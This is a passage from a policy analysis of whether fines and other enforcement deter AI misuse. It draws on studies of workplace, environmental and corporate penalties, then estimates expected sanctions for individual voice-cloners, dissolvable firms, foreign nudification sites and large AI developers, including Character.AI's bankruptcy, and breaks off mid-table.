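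The result is less secure than the ratio suggests. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had filtered out, the average fall shrank to 0.92 percent and was no longer significant on one of their two statistical tests. The size of the fine also did not predict the size of the reputational loss, so a regulator could not expect to double the loss by doubling the fine.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found almost no reputational loss among polluters. They studied 478 environmental violations by American companies between 1980 and 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report. The main figures here come from a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova. Shares fell by 1.69 percent on average when the first report was of an allegation, and by 1.58 percent when it was of formal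 charges. Fines and damages averaged $13.2 million where the amounts were known, and clean-up and compliance averaged $93.6 million. Together, these legal costs could account for the whole fall. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, reputation made up about a fifth of the loss, too little to distinguish from zero.

In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis on the original period and confirmed its result. In more recent data, share prices fell less, and the reputational loss was again insignificant.

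The studies differ mainly in whom the companies had harmed. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier study of 283 violations, gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, who don't buy electroplating, while the company's customers get the same product as before and have little reason to leave. If a bank cheats its customers, they can take their money elsewhere, and others who hear about it may do the same. Armour and colleagues found the same pattern within their sample, where shares did not fall when the victims were outsiders.

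The size of the legal costs also affects the comparison. American polluters faced clean-up bills that could account for the whole fall in their share price. The British fines averaged 0.15 percent of a company's value, so almost any fall in the share price would have been several times larger. The ratio of nine between the share-price loss and the fine therefore partly reflects how small the fines were.

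Many of the worst harms from AI fall on people who are not the company's customers and so have no business to take elsewhere. They include the people whose faces Clearview copied, the women whom "nudify" sites undress, and the voters who heard Steve Kramer's cloned Biden voice. Some harms do fall on a company's own users. A 2023 breach at OpenAI exposed the titles of ChatGPT users' conversations. Grok altered photographs that people had posted on X, which might drive away users and advertisers.

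These studies cover publicly traded companies, but many AI developers are private. Investors and customers may also punish an AI company more readily now than they punished polluters in 1990. But where the victims are strangers to the company, a regulator should assume that the market will add little to its penalty, so fines would have to be larger to deter as much. In the British sample, fines in such cases were only slightly larger, at 0.19 percent of company value against 0.13 percent in other cases.

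## Whether enforcement changes behaviour

A fall in a company's share price after a sanction shows what investors expect the sanction to cost that company. It doesn't show general deterrence, which means that other companies behave better afterwards. A penalty could deter other companies even if nobody ever paid it, as long as they feared being penalised themselves.

Simple comparisons of breach rates rarely show whether enforcement changed behaviour. If an agency fines ten companies and finds a fifth fewer breaches in the industry the next year, the fines may have worked, but companies may also have needed a year to adjust to a new law, or the agency may have inspected less. Comparing fined companies with others can also understate the effect of fines, because agencies tend to fine the worst offenders, who will probably break more rules the next year than the average company even if the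 fine improves their behaviour.

An agency could directly test whether collecting penalties deters violations by collecting a randomly chosen half of the penalties it imposes, dropping the rest, and letting the industry know. If companies that heard about collected penalties behaved no better than companies that heard about dropped ones, collection would matter little for deterrence. No agency is likely to forgive half its penalties for research, so economists have instead used lotteries that agencies were already running, arbitrary cutoffs in agency rules, and models of how companies respond to a schedule of penalties. Much of this work concerns factories and other workplaces, where inspectors can count violations.

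### Publicity before payment

In May 2009, OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA never told the public about the cutoff. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure how bad press for one employer affected others nearby.

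Employers with penalties of $39,000 and $41,000 are much alike, and they couldn't aim to stay below the cutoff because they didn't know it existed. In Johnson (2017), a draft of the same paper, penalties did not bunch on either side of the cutoff, which suggests that inspectors weren't steering cases across it either.

The regional offices followed the rule loosely, so a penalty just over the line raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. When a penalty fell just above the cutoff, later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers found 0.45 fewer violations on average. Since only about a quarter of those penalties led to an extra press release, the effect of one release is

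0.45 / 0.26 = 1.7 fewer violations

Workplaces near an employer just below the cutoff for a press release averaged 2.36 violations, and a press release reduced that number by about 73 percent. The improvement lasted for the three years Johnson studied. Employers in other sectors did not improve, however close they were. In the same sector, accidents that killed a worker or put at least three in the hospital also became rarer, so employers were not just getting better at passing inspections.

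Johnson's published article estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to have the same effect as one press release. An earlier draft put the number at 40 or more, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Even 40 is a lot for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1 percent of workplaces a year.

Employers on either side of the cutoff owed almost the same amount, so the money can't explain the difference. The releases also reported the penalties OSHA first set, before any settlement reduced them. This is strong evidence that an announced penalty can change behavior before the agency has collected anything.

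But workplaces improved only in areas where labor unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself was unionized. Johnson argues that workers with bargaining power could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay, and employers acted early to avoid that. Violations of other standards fell at least as much as violations involving the hazards a release described. This is evidence against the main alternative explanation, that the releases made employers more afraid of OSHA, because those employers should have hurried to fix the described hazards in particular.

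The union result is less certain than the main one because unions aren't randomly distributed across places. Strongly unionized areas may also have had more local reporters, for example, and the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the article, notes that local news coverage made the releases more effective. The releases may also have been slightly more effective because they were new. New England and the Southeast had used a $40,000 cutoff since at least 2002, and the effect there before 2009 was slightly smaller than the effect after 2009 across all the regions studied.

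### What an inspection does

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent further at the inspected workplaces (plausibly anywhere from 2 to 18 percent), and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent further. The study found no sign that inspected employers lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

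The design is slightly weaker than the title suggests. In a review under the same title, the US Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate" because the researchers didn't have the list from which the state had drawn its names. They therefore built their own comparison group, which may include employers whom the state selected but inspectors skipped. A large error is unlikely because injuries in the two groups had followed similar paths before the inspections.

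Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a funder's summary of a later study, covers all 13,251 dangerous workplaces that entered a federal OSHA inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen cut serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 percent of the time. This understates the effect of an inspection, because within three years inspectors had also visited about a quarter of the workplaces that weren't chosen, and they never reached a fifth of those that were. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection in the program prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. Arnold Ventures gives a more conservative estimate of 0.8. At about $3,400 per inspection,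 these estimates imply that OSHA spent between $1,400 and $4,250 for each serious injury prevented.

Neither California's lottery nor the federal one can separate the effect of the fine from the effect of the inspection. An inspector who finds an unguarded roof orders the employer to fix it and may come back, so the employer might have fixed it even without a penalty. The results therefore support inspecting AI companies, but not fining companies that nobody has inspected.

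More inspections don't always help, either. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers worked with the pollution regulator on an experiment with 960 industrial plants. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the experiment, 481 plants were guaranteed one inspection early in the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each of the next three quarters. That makes about three a year, more than twice as many as the 479 comparison plants. The regulator could not choose which plants got the extra visits.

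Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that the extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. They think this was because the lottery sent inspectors to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose for itself, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. Using a model of the regulator's choices, they estimated that inspections it targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

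The experiment raised d, the chance of detection in the expected-sanction formula, mostly for plants whose breaches were too mild for the regulator to punish heavily. If a, the chance that the agency acts, is close to zero for such a plant, doubling d adds almost nothing to the expected sanction. Targeting also matters in the American evidence, where Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it would help most.

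Random inspections can still show how common breaches are, which targeted ones cannot. New York City's enforcers checked only employers that had already published a bias audit, so they could not tell how common breaches were among the others.

### Raising the stakes for repeat offenders

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes a plant with serious or repeated breaches of the air-pollution rules as a "high priority violator", and inspects it more often and fines it more heavily until it cleans up. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2019), a draft of a later article, describes a Texas oil refinery that was given this status in 2011, after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open and benzene leaked. The next year, the refinery was fined twice the usual amount for a small release much like others before 2011. It then paid for two sets of improvements and lost the status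 in 2013.

In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the effect of the EPA's practice of penalising repeat violators more heavily than first-time ones. They had no experiment, so they used records of inspections, fines and investments at American plants (some 2.5 million quarterly observations in the draft) to estimate how much plants would spend to avoid the EPA's attention. In the published article's simulations, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if the EPA collected the same total in fines but charged first-time and repeat violators alike. To hold the damage steady without heavier penalties for repeat violators, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519 percent.

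A hypothetical example shows why escalating penalties can be so effective. Suppose a polluting plant could end its breaches with a $300,000 upgrade. Under a flat penalty of $2,000 a quarter, polluting forever would cost the plant $80,000 in present value at 2.5 percent interest a quarter, so it keeps polluting. If the agency instead charges $1,000 a quarter in the first year and $10,000 a quarter after that, polluting forever would cost about $366,000 in present value, so the plant upgrades during the first year and never pays the higher rate. The agency collects at most $4,000, so the escalating system would look weak if judged by penalties collected, even though only that system ends the breaches.

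A regulator can therefore deter a great deal while collecting little in fines, but only if companies believe it would collect the higher sums. The estimates also depend on the model. The draft estimated that removing escalation would raise pollution damage by 267 percent rather than 164. It also estimated that high-priority status cost a plant as much as a $10,900 fine every quarter, on top of actual fines and inspections. Blundell and colleagues suggest this status may hurt the plant's reputation and its relations with neighbors.

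Federal prosecutors appear to do the opposite with large companies. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, examines US criminal cases against publicly traded companies from 2001 to 2018. It covers prosecutions rather than agency penalties, though its sums include payments in related civil suits. Of the 272 companies, 51 faced prosecution more than once.

| | Prosecuted once (221 companies) | Prosecuted repeatedly (51 companies) |
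|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | $122m | $256m |
| Penalty as a share of assets | 16.84% | 0.22% |
| Penalty as a share of revenue | 19.28% | 0.55% |

At these rates, a one-time offender with $100 million in assets would pay $16.8 million. A repeat offender with $100 billion would pay $220 million, a larger sum but only 0.22% of its assets. Repeat offenders also paid less, relative to their size, for later offenses than for their first. HSBC paid $1.9 billion over money laundering in 2012, then $110 million over currency trading, then $192 million over tax evasion by its American clients, and prosecutors deferred charges each time.

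The article concludes that fines alone probably don't deter the largest companies, and recommends pursuing executives. That may be right, but the comparison can't prove it. A bank with 200,000 employees has far more chances to break the law than a company with 200, and prosecutors gain more attention by going after it. A few small companies with fines close to everything they owned may also account for much of the one-time offenders' 16.84 percent. The article concedes that its other evidence, a rise in complaints and reports of suspicious activity, could reflect more reporting as well as more crime. The figures do show that the dollar amount of a penalty is a poor guide to how heavily it burdens a company, which matters for any AI law with a fixed maximum.

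### When a fine becomes a price

Repeat offenders may come to treat fines as a running cost. The best-known study of that effect, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), took place in 1998 in ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centers. Parents who came at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. After twelve weeks the centers dropped the fine without explanation.

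| Late arrivals per center per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled after the day-care centers began fining parents for them, and stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the fine gave parents information. The contract had never specified a penalty for frequent lateness, so parents had imagined something unpleasant, perhaps losing their child's place. Once the centers set a fine, parents concluded that it was the worst that could happen, and removing it gave them no reason to change their minds.

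The day-care centers in Haifa always detected late pickups and added the fines to parents' monthly bills, so collection was nearly certain. The fine still failed, whereas OSHA's press releases changed behavior before anyone had paid. Reliable collection does not deter people if the fine is less than the conduct is worth to them. The Haifa fine was less than the price of an hour's babysitting in Israel at the time, which was 15 to 20 shekels.

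Gneezy and Rustichini studied only ten day-care centers, too few to show that fines generally backfire, and they say themselves that a very large fine would probably have kept parents punctual. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation to people in online surveys and got the opposite result, with people expecting to be late less when there was a fine. But surveys measure what people think they would do, and few people expect to weigh a $2.70 fine against another half hour at work.

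Low fines are riskiest for a regulator when it is new and companies don't yet know how far it will go. Companies may learn more from a first fine of £50,000 for running a "nudification" site than from anything else the regulator ever publishes. If nothing worse follows, other sites can treat £50,000 as a business cost and carry on. Schelling's argument implies that publishing a scale of fines makes a regulator's threat more credible, but a low scale leads companies to expect small punishments. The EPA avoids this by reserving harsher penalties for plants that pay a fine and don't change.

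### Age checks on pornography sites

Britain's Online Safety Act is the nearest thing to a test of penalties on the internet. In January 2025 Ofcom opened an enforcement program on age checks across the pornography industry (*Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content*, 2025). By 2026 nearly 80 percent of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK had age checks. Yet by October companies had paid less than 2 percent of the fines Ofcom had imposed under the Act.

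The two numbers describe different groups. Ofcom had no reason to fine sites that added age checks in time, so the fined sites are largely those that the threat did not persuade. Suppose 80 out of 100 sites comply, Ofcom fines ten of the rest, and one pays. The collection rate by number of cases is 10 percent, even though the law has changed the behavior of 80 percent of the sites. A more effective threat leaves a more stubborn group of offenders, so its collection rate may look worse.

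Ofcom had fined only 11 providers under the whole Act by October 2026. One provider can run several sites, but most of the sites with age checks had probably never been part of a case that ended in a fine. If enforcement led those sites to add the checks, it did so because their providers feared what Ofcom might do.

Several other things could have led them to comply. Many large companies obey a new law because it is the law. A large site may also fear a court-ordered block far more than an unpaid fine. Other countries were bringing in age-check laws around the same time, and a company that has to build a system for one of them can reuse it in Britain. The list of 100 also changes. A site that blocks British visitors drops off it, while sites without checks may gain visitors who don't want to prove their age.

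All British sites came under the Act's duties, so there is no comparison group, and the 80 percent figure can't separate these explanations. The dates when sites added their checks would help. A cluster just after the duties began would point to the law itself or the general threat, and a cluster among similar sites just after each fine would point to the fines.

Individual cases are a little easier to interpret. On September 4, 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced that a pornography provider had introduced age checks as the regulator fined it £700,000 for not having them and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. AVS Group also added proper checks, although it left its fine unpaid. Ending the breach removes the risk of further penalties and of a block, so an investigation may well change what a site does even if Ofcom never collects the money. But other sites can see that AVS complied late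 and hadn't paid. If more of them conclude that they can wait until Ofcom investigates them, the share with age checks should start to fall.

### What carries over to AI

The AI cases so far have no comparison groups. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of Italy's order in 2023, and Amazon had changed its advertising practices before the higher court in Luxembourg annulled its fine. Regulators had ordered both companies to change, so neither case shows the effect of a fine alone.

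The workplace studies apply best to identifiable companies that have staff and want to stay in business. A press release about one AI company's penalty will reach its competitors through the trade press, as OSHA's releases did. Since only employers in the same sector responded to OSHA, a penalty for a biased hiring tool probably won't make chatbot companies more careful. Deterrence also requires that someone with leverage over the company cares about the violation. Engineers who could easily find other jobs might fill the role that unions filled for OSHA, as might business customers with their own legal departments. The people whose photographs a "nudify" site has altered have no such leverage over it.

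Repeated inspection can also be used for AI, and may be easier than in a factory. A regulator can test a chatbot every week through ordinary accounts, without a site visit, and can escalate if the same failure keeps appearing. But if a developer can close one firm and open another, it can avoid escalation because the new firm has no record of breaches.

Almost none of this helps deter anonymous users. Publicity about an unnamed offender shames nobody, although it may frighten amateurs who don't know how rarely agencies find people like them. One-off acts leave no room for a second inspection or a higher fine. Steve Kramer's cloned-voice calls were over before the FCC heard of them, so only his knowledge of earlier cases could have deterred him. Hosts abroad are an intermediate case, because many are identifiable and have a steady business, but a critical press release in London or Rome may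 never reach anyone whose opinion they value.

Regulators could produce better evidence than this at little cost. An agency that has found 200 AI services in apparent breach, but has the staff to write to only 50 in the first six months, could choose the 50 at random and test all 200 at the end of that period. If the 50 had improved much more than the other 150, the letters would have worked. The agency could then fine some of the services that still hadn't complied, again in random order, and see whether the fines improved compliance further. OSHA chose workplaces to inspect by lottery for years, mainly because it couldn't inspect them all.

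## Weighing the threat against four kinds of AI actor

No single estimate of how well penalties deter AI misuse would fit every actor. When 4chan received a fine that would worry a British phone company, its lawyer sent back a cartoon hamster. The expected-sanction formula, S = d × a × f × c × F, therefore has to be worked out for a particular actor. Four common ones are an individual with a public AI tool, a small firm that can dissolve, a foreign developer with no local assets, and a large AI company.

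In the tables, "evidence" marks a figure taken from real cases or official records, sometimes from a single one. "Assumption" marks a guess that anyone with better information should replace. Each range runs from the product of all the low inputs to the product of all the high ones, so the true figure probably lies well inside it. The calculations leave out legal fees, lost customers and criminal charges.

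### An individual using a public AI tool

Suppose a man in the United States clones a politician's voice and makes a few thousand calls under someone else's phone number, as Steve Kramer did.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced penalty (F) | $6m | $6m | Evidence: Kramer |
| FCC identifies the caller (d) | 1% | 20% | Assumption |
| FCC brings a case (a) | 10% | 50% | Assumption |
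| Share surviving to the final order (f) | 100% | 100% | Evidence: Kramer, who never contested it |
| Justice Department sues to collect (part of c) | 2 in 9 | 2 in 9 | Evidence: FCC referrals, 2018–2023 |
| What he owns that a court can reach (rest of c) | $5,000 | $150,000 | Assumption |

He can't pay more than he owns, so c × F comes to the chance of a suit times his assets:

Low: 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 × (2/9 × $5,000) = about $1

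High: 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × (2/9 × $150,000) = about $3,300

A scammer who expects to clear $20,000 would go ahead at either figure, but a hoaxer who gains only amusement might not. The hoaxer is also the most likely to believe the $6 million headline.

The low chance of detection weakens the threat most, especially against a careful caller. If the FCC identified every caller, the high estimate would rise to about $16,700 and the low one to $111. If the Justice Department sued every time, they would rise to $15,000 and $5. Collection looks like the weakest factor because c is only about half of one percent even in the high case, but that is mostly because F is so large.

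Phone companies already have to know their customers, but the rule doesn't say how. The FCC (2026) has asked for comment on requiring the company that puts a call onto the network to collect each customer's name, physical address, government ID number and a second phone number. High-volume customers would also have to say what their calls are for, and the phone company would check incorporation papers and similar records. The proposal is modeled on the checks banks do to prevent money laundering. Payment in cryptocurrency or a brand-new website would count as a warning sign.

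The FCC also proposes to penalize phone companies for each call. At an illustrative $1,000 a call, Lingo Telecom would have faced a penalty of almost $4 million for the 3,978 Kramer calls it gave its top grade, about twice the fine the FCC proposed at the time. The per-call penalty may matter more than the ID checks, because it shifts the threat from a caller with nothing to lose to a company with a license and assets.

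The burden would fall on honest customers, who would have to hand over ID to get a phone line, and on small phone companies. The FCC asks about both, and about how to keep the collected data private. Determined criminals will use stolen identities. It is also unclear whether the checks would have stopped Kramer, because he was a customer of one of Lingo's long-standing business clients, not of Lingo itself. The FCC also asks whether phone companies should collect more information from customers who use dialing platforms with weak checks of their own, which is much closer to what went wrong in his case.

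A different remedy is to let the FCC bring its own collection suits. If it had sued over the seven of nine referrals that the Justice Department didn't pursue, and each suit cost $300,000 and each defendant had $150,000, it would have spent $2.1 million to collect at most $1.05 million. The FCC would have to justify that loss by the suits' effect on other callers. The main objection is that a separate department now reviews each case before anyone has to pay, and the FCC, having already found someone liable, would be a poor judge of whether to sue. Defendants could still have a jury trial, but many would settle to avoid the expense.

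### A small firm that can dissolve

The FTC's cases against sellers of AI money-making schemes give the best figures for a firm that can spend its customers' money and close.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced judgment (F) | $20m | $20m | Evidence: between Air AI's $18m and Automators AI's $21.8m |
| Detection (d) | 5% | 30% | Assumption |
| Agency action (a) | 10% | 50% | Assumption |
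| Share not suspended (f) | 0.3% | 9% | Evidence: Air AI and Automators AI |
| Share of that collected (c) | 100% | 100% | Assumption |

Low: 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 1 × $20 million = $300

High: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.09 × 1 × $20 million = $270,000

If we also assume the owners kept between a tenth and a half of the $20 million after paying for advertising and staff, they gained $2 million to $10 million. Even the high estimate is less than a seventh of the smaller gain. It is that low because of f, the share of the judgment the FTC recovers. If the FTC could recover the whole judgment, the high estimate would be $3 million, enough to deter an owner who expected to keep $2 million.

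These sellers were accused of fraud, but a start-up that builds a real product and runs out of money can be just as hard to penalize, as Character.AI has shown.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but it never came close to covering its costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

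Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Families had sued over the suicides of teenagers, and in January Kentucky had brought the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The legal trouble surely hurt, but the company was also spending twice its best month's revenue on computing, which could have ruined it without any action by a regulator.

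Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* (1995), which outlines rules that in substance still apply, explains the exception for regulators. A government can continue suing a bankrupt company to enforce safety laws, and can enforce an order to change a product, but it cannot enforce a judgment for money. Kentucky can therefore pursue its case, but it has to wait with the company's other creditors to collect any penalty.

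A fine against a company in liquidation would be near the back of the line for payment. The U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate* sets the order. Lenders with collateral have generally taken what secures their loans before this distribution begins. Priority claims, which include the costs of the bankruptcy itself, are paid first, followed by ordinary creditors such as suppliers, then ordinary creditors who filed late. Fines, penalties and punitive damages come after all of these. According to the Senate report on the law, penalties are in effect paid only from money that would otherwise go back to the bankrupt company.

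However, a penalty that compensates the claim holder for an actual financial loss ranks with ordinary creditors' claims. An injured family's claim for medical bills would qualify. A refund that an agency seeks for customers is less certain to qualify, since the agency did not lose the money.

Suppose $40 million is left after the costs of a case, ordinary creditors are owed $50 million, and a state has won a $30 million penalty. Under the existing order, the ordinary creditors get 80 cents on the dollar and the state gets nothing. If penalties ranked equally, everyone would get 50 cents, and the state's $15 million would come entirely from the other creditors. The best argument for the existing order is that moving penalties up would punish the landlord and the unpaid supplier for what the company did.

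Character.AI filed under Chapter 11, which lets a company reorganize or sell itself under court supervision. The order in which creditors are paid is less rigid there than in liquidation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that judges may not rank penalties behind other claims merely because they are penalties (American Bankruptcy Institute, *Categorical Subordination Still Kicking*). But a creditor who objects to a reorganization plan can insist on at least what liquidation would have paid, so ordinary creditors can usually stay ahead of a fine.

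Character.AI has little money to distribute to its creditors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney won a license to some of Character.AI's technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, against debts of more than $50 million. If losses continued at August's rate until the planned closing on December 31, they would use up more than $20 million, and costs like these are paid before ordinary debts. A judge was due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8.

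According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets free of all claims. If the judge agrees, a new owner can keep running the chatbots and will generally owe nothing for what the company did.

The states got more by objecting to the sale of Character.AI than they are likely to get in penalties. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general opposed the opening offer of $10 million, which put no privacy limits on the buyer. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs, had been incorporated a day before it made the offer, and Character.AI asked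 to keep the name of its financial backer secret. Under the terms announced after the auction, the new owner gets no accounts or data of users under 18.

The states also wanted the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale, but the announced sale includes the models. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that deleting children's chats doesn't remove what a model learned from them. He cites a 2022 case in which the FTC made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built on children's data from its Kurbo weight-loss program. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from, so a court could find out which models are affected.

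For deterrence, how quickly a company collapses matters as much as the order of payment. A start-up with $60 million in cash that loses $9 million a month will run out of money within seven months. Ofcom's Grok investigation has already lasted longer than that without reaching a provisional finding. A regulator that relies on such a company's bank balance when it opens a case will greatly overestimate c.

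### Bonds and insurance

With a bond, the company pays a fee to a surety, a firm that promises to pay a set sum if the company breaks the law and can't pay what it owes. This keeps the money out of reach of dishonest owners and other creditors.

For the money-making schemes, a $500,000 bond would cost $10,000 a year, assuming a 2 percent annual fee. With the high values of d and a, it would add 0.15 × $500,000, or $75,000, to the expected sanction, which is too little to deter an owner who expects to keep $2 million. Deterring that owner would take a bond of more than $11 million, which would cost about $230,000 a year, and most honest start-ups would give up before they opened. A modest bond would mainly help because customers would get some of their money back and sureties would refuse to back people with a history of fraud.

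Insurance works better for a start-up with a real product. An insurer that has to pay injured users has a reason to ask how the product was tested, and can charge more if the testing was poor. But policies often exclude fines, so insurance would help victims more than it would make penalties credible. Insurers also have little past data for pricing harm by chatbots, and may refuse to cover it. If no insurer sold the cover, a law requiring it would in effect ban the product.

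### A foreign developer without local assets

One kind of actor is a "nudification" site that has British users but no other presence in Britain. The UK has the best evidence on this kind of actor because Ofcom has fined many small sites abroad.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine (F) | £55,000 | £1.05m | Evidence: Itai Tech and AVS Group |
| Detection (d) | 50% | 100% | Assumption: the site is public |
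| Ofcom brings a case (a) | 5% | 25% | Assumption |
| Share surviving (f) | 100% | 100% | Assumption |
| Collection (c) | 0% | 2% | Evidence: Clearview AI, and Ofcom's record to October 2026 |

Low: zero

High: 1 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.02 × £1.05 million = £5,250

Assuming a site earns £300,000 a year from British visitors, it can ignore either amount. Collection is clearly the weak factor. If Ofcom could collect 98 percent, as it does overall from the companies it regulates, the high estimate would be about £257,000.

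The European Union has created a much bigger threat on paper. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as the European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban fills a gap in the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission is investigating Grok. That act covers platforms and search engines but probably not a stand-alone nudification app, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*.

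The AI Act's maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A nudification site with annual sales of €2 million therefore faces at most €140,000. If it keeps a fifth of its sales as profit, it earns €400,000 a year, so the fine wouldn't deter it even if detection, pursuit and collection were all certain. Legislators wanted the lower cap to protect honest start-ups from ruin, but it also protects small firms whose whole business is illegal. An order to withdraw the product would cost such a site much more than the fine.

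*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge a law. A more worrying sign came earlier, when a national regulator told Tech Policy Press that nobody had yet fully worked out how national authorities and the EU's AI Office would share enforcement (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

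One remedy is to make directors personally liable. A company can stay out of Europe more easily than its owners can, since they may want to holiday there or work for someone else. If Ofcom could collect £100,000 from a director in one case out of five, it would recover an average of £20,000 more per case, about as much as it now collects on a £1 million fine. The main advantage is that directors may fear arrest or a travel ban more than losing the money.

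To hold owners personally liable, governments would have to identify those who hide behind companies registered abroad and win the cooperation of other countries. This objection is strongest where the conduct is lawful in the owner's home country. Arresting an American forum owner at a European airport over speech that the US Constitution protects would start a diplomatic quarrel. The objection is much weaker for someone who sells nude pictures of people who never agreed to them. Limiting personal liability to conduct that both countries forbid would remove most of the problem.

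A cheaper reform would be for every regulator to publish its collection rate, as Ireland's data-protection regulator in effect does. This would cost almost nothing and would embarrass agencies that announce fines and then neglect to collect them. Evaders would also see how weak the threat is, but sites like 4chan already know that, and publication would mainly inform the legislators who decide whether to fund collection. Agencies might respond by fining only those who are sure to pay, so they should also publish the cases they decided not to pursue because they expected no money.

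### A large AI company or platform

Regulators have little trouble collecting penalties from a large company, so deterrence depends on how large a penalty the law allows and how much of it a regulator dares to impose. The table applies the legal maximums to a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion.

| Law | Maximum penalty | For this developer | Share of annual revenue | Applies from |
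|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses such as nudification | €35m or 7% of turnover | $3.5bn | 7% | December 2, 2026 for nudification |
| EU AI Act, duty to mark AI-generated output | €15m or 3% of turnover | $1.5bn | 3% | August 2, 2026; December 2 for older systems |
| California's SB 53 | $1m per violation | $1m | 0.002% | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m to $3m | 0.002% to 0.006% | January 1, 2027 |

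SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. The legislature originally approved penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. A developer with annual revenue of about $50 billion would take in $1 million every ten and a half minutes.

The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began general enforcement of the AI Act in August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They do not appear to have announced a fine under it yet, and California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53.

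Suppose the developer skips a required safety step to release a model two months early and gains $100 million by doing so. In Europe, the inputs might be as follows.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
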